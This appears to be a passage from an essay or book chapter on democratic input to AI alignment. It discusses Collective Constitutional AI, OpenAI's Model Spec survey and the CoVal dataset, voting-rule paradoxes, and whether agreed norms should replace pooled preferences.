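OpenAI funded some of the early experiments. According to a talk on OpenAI's forum, its grant programme on democratic input to AI chose ten teams from almost 1,000 applications, and the teams tested their prototypes with real people. In another trial, described in *OpenAI x DFT*, 500 people sampled to represent the US population gave their moral intuitions about divisive requests, such as a user asking for advice about abortion. The organisers compiled these intuitions into a "moral graph" for use in training.

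*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the most complete experiment. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, leaving 275.

The researchers then needed a rule for choosing among these statements. An algorithm sorted participants into two opinion groups by their votes, and the researchers scored each statement $s$ by its group-aware consensus, which multiplies the shares of agreement in the groups:

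$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score to qualify was 0.723.

This rule protects small groups, and it can reverse a ranking by total support. Suppose one group contains 95% of the participants. If 90% of that group and 75% of the other group accept a statement, it has 89% support overall, but it scores 0.675 and fails. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes. Huang and colleagues chose this measure to guard against the tyranny of the majority, which is a good reason, but the participants had no say in the choice.

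About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. A model trained on the public version was less biased than one trained on Anthropic's on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and about as good at mathematics and language. The researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. They kept the rest of the training the same, so the public changed the principles but not the loss.

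In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of up to 20 prompts and explain their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to its interpretation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. The participants, who did not review the Model Spec themselves, agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models used these disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the changes and deferred or rejected others, but nobody checked the final proposals with the participants.

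The same study produced the CoVal dataset, which earlier supplied real rankings for testing DPO and Nash learning. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, explain that participants also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add criteria of their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. To score a new answer, the researchers add up the criteria it meets, giving each one a weight of

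$$\text{average rating} \times \sqrt[4]{\text{number of people who rated it}}$$

This formula gives a weight of 10 both to a criterion that 16 people rate at an average of 5 and to a criterion that one person writes and rates at 10. Adding up the ratings instead would give the 16 people eight times as much influence as the one. In a follow-up study with 982 people, participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, so the scores contain information about what people want. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that different ways of combining the ratings favour different ideas of alignment, and they released the raw data so that others can try alternatives.

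| Exercise | Participants | What they supplied | Who chose how to combine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral graph trial | 500 Americans | Moral intuitions | The organisers |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 Americans | Rules of behaviour and votes on them | The researchers |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rankings of answers, with reasons | OpenAI |
| CoVal | The same people | Criteria and ratings | The researchers |

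None of these exercises let the public choose the aggregation rule.

### Can people vote on a voting rule?

People could vote on the rule, but someone must first decide how to count the votes, and the choice of method matters. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 members of a hypothetical citizens' assembly rank three losses, A, B and C.

| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
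| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda rule picks C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and recounts, picks A. Ranked pairs, which resolves a majority cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, picks B. Each loss wins under one of the three rules, and a vote on which rule to use could have the same problem.

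Gabriel acknowledges this danger of a regress and doesn't claim to remove it. He cites Amartya Sen's view that no perfect system for combining people's values is likely to exist, and suggests that democratic debate can still compare the proposals and build support for the better ones. An assembly can also stop the regress in practice by narrowing its choice to two options. All three rules then pick the option that most people prefer, so the assembly avoids the dispute about counting.

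The difficulty then moves to whoever narrows the choice, because the organisers of this assembly can get any result by choosing the order of the votes. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. If the organisers put A against B first and the winner against C, then C wins. If they start with B against C, A wins, and if they start with C against A, B wins.

The public exercises also gave their organisers this kind of power. OpenAI selected the prompts and had models write the answers, and including a refusal among the answers can be enough to change which one wins. Moderators in Huang and colleagues' study removed proposals that they thought training could not carry out, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity. Participants there could at least vote on each other's ideas, but in CoVal nobody else saw the criteria a participant wrote, so an idea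 the organisers had missed couldn't gather support.

People also differ in how easily they can take part. Julia Li (2026) warns in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that participation puts the burden of working out and communicating values on the affected groups, and that the results may depend on whether a society has the institutions to support this. Paying participants and providing interpreters would reduce the problem, but people who work long hours would still find it harder to attend an assembly.

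Few people know enough mathematics to say whether they would prefer a logistic loss or a squared one. Even when asked for rules in plain language, participants in Huang and colleagues' pilot studies were often confused about what to propose if they saw no examples. The researchers eventually screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, which improved the data but excluded some of the people whom chatbots affect.

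### Voting on consequences

People can judge what a loss does without understanding how it works, just as a patient can choose between two treatments by comparing their likely effects without knowing the chemistry. The public could choose among stated consequences, and engineers could then look for a loss that produces the chosen ones. For the question about frankness, a ballot might contain the first two columns of this table.

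| What should the chatbot do when people disagree? | What happens to the hundred people | A method that could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority, however narrow | 55 get their favourite answer and 45 their least favourite | Nash learning |
| Look for a widely acceptable answer | 45 get their favourite and 55 their second choice | The standard loss, trained on all the votes |
| Vary the answer in proportion to first choices | Each answer is someone's favourite about half the time and their least favourite a quarter of the time | Several reward models that represent different views |

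Something similar has worked in research on economic rules. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which Koster and colleagues collected data on people's behavior and preferences, trained AI agents to propose new rules, and had people vote on the outcomes. The participants judged the results without designing the rules.

One prompt gives voters too little information, however. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) points out that people will use a decision rule repeatedly, so they should judge it by its effects on them across all those decisions. A voter who likes cautious compromises on medical questions may not want them in jokes. The ballot should therefore show how each option affects responses to several kinds of prompt, including some it handles badly, and perhaps let voters choose different options for different subjects.

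The engineers also have to deliver what the public chose. If people vote to follow the majority, training on the majority verdicts of small panels can still put Hedged first, as an earlier calculation showed. An independent group should therefore test the trained model on people who disagree and count how many get their favourite answer and how many get their least favourite. If the public asks for properties that no rule can combine, the engineers should say so and put the conflict to a vote instead of quietly dropping one.

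This arrangement gives each of the five candidates a role. Engineers can keep full control of settings such as numerical precision. Annotators supply evidence about what people want, a representative sample of the public chooses among the consequences, and company leaders are accountable for carrying out the choice. Regulators can require the process and protect the rights that no vote should override. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues for institutions that do this continuously and let affected communities contest decisions later. A small developer can't afford its own assembly, but it could adopt the results of a shared one. An assembly is worth its cost only for serious and persistent disagreements, which are a small part of what a chatbot deals with.

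### Should agreed norms replace pooled preferences?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would object that pooled preferences are the wrong target for AI, even with a better vote on how to pool them. In their view, preferences are evidence about people's values and reasons, and AI should follow norms that the affected people have negotiated for its role. Just as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, a chatbot should meet agreed standards for a good assistant.

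They argue that much preference training already works this way, although developers describe it differently. An annotator who marks one answer as less harmful is judging it by a standard, and may enjoy the other answer more. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories, but this doesn't mean they think it is acceptable. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale likewise note that comparisons don't let annotators separate their own preferences from their view of the public good.

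If annotators are applying an agreed standard, the developer can choose the aggregation rule that applies it most accurately, which may mean weighting annotators unequally. If most annotators fail to recognise antisemitic tropes, for example, weighting everyone equally will produce a model that repeats them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people whom a harm affects most, and in some cases giving them a veto, as when copyright holders can veto the copying of their work. The agreed standard would justify these weights, and people can debate that standard without knowing how the training works.

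Norms may also be easier to agree on than rankings of every possible answer. Huang and colleagues scored how divided their participants were on each statement, from 0 (everyone on the same side) to 1 (an even split), and the median score was only 0.25. But people can agree on a general principle and disagree about what it requires, as the PRISM participants did about truthfulness. The public constitution also had no rule for conflicts between its principles, so the model had to balance them.

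*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges and cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that courts must balance competing interests when existing rules don't decide a case. A judge then gives reasons, which later courts can use. When a model is trained on comparisons, the loss helps set the balance between competing interests, and the dataset usually contains no reasons for the preferences.

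Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several options for when people can't agree. Developers could follow the norms that people would hypothetically agree on, but whoever guesses what those norms are gains much of the power the negotiation was meant to share. Where an answer hardly affects anyone else, each person can have a system that follows their own goals, such as a chatbot with a frankness setting. Where the potential harm to others is serious, they hope people will at least agree on minimum safety standards. These options don't settle cases where people must share one answer and several answers meet every agreed standard. For example, a public health service that uses a single chatbot to explain a vaccine's side effects would still have to choose between the 55 and the 45.
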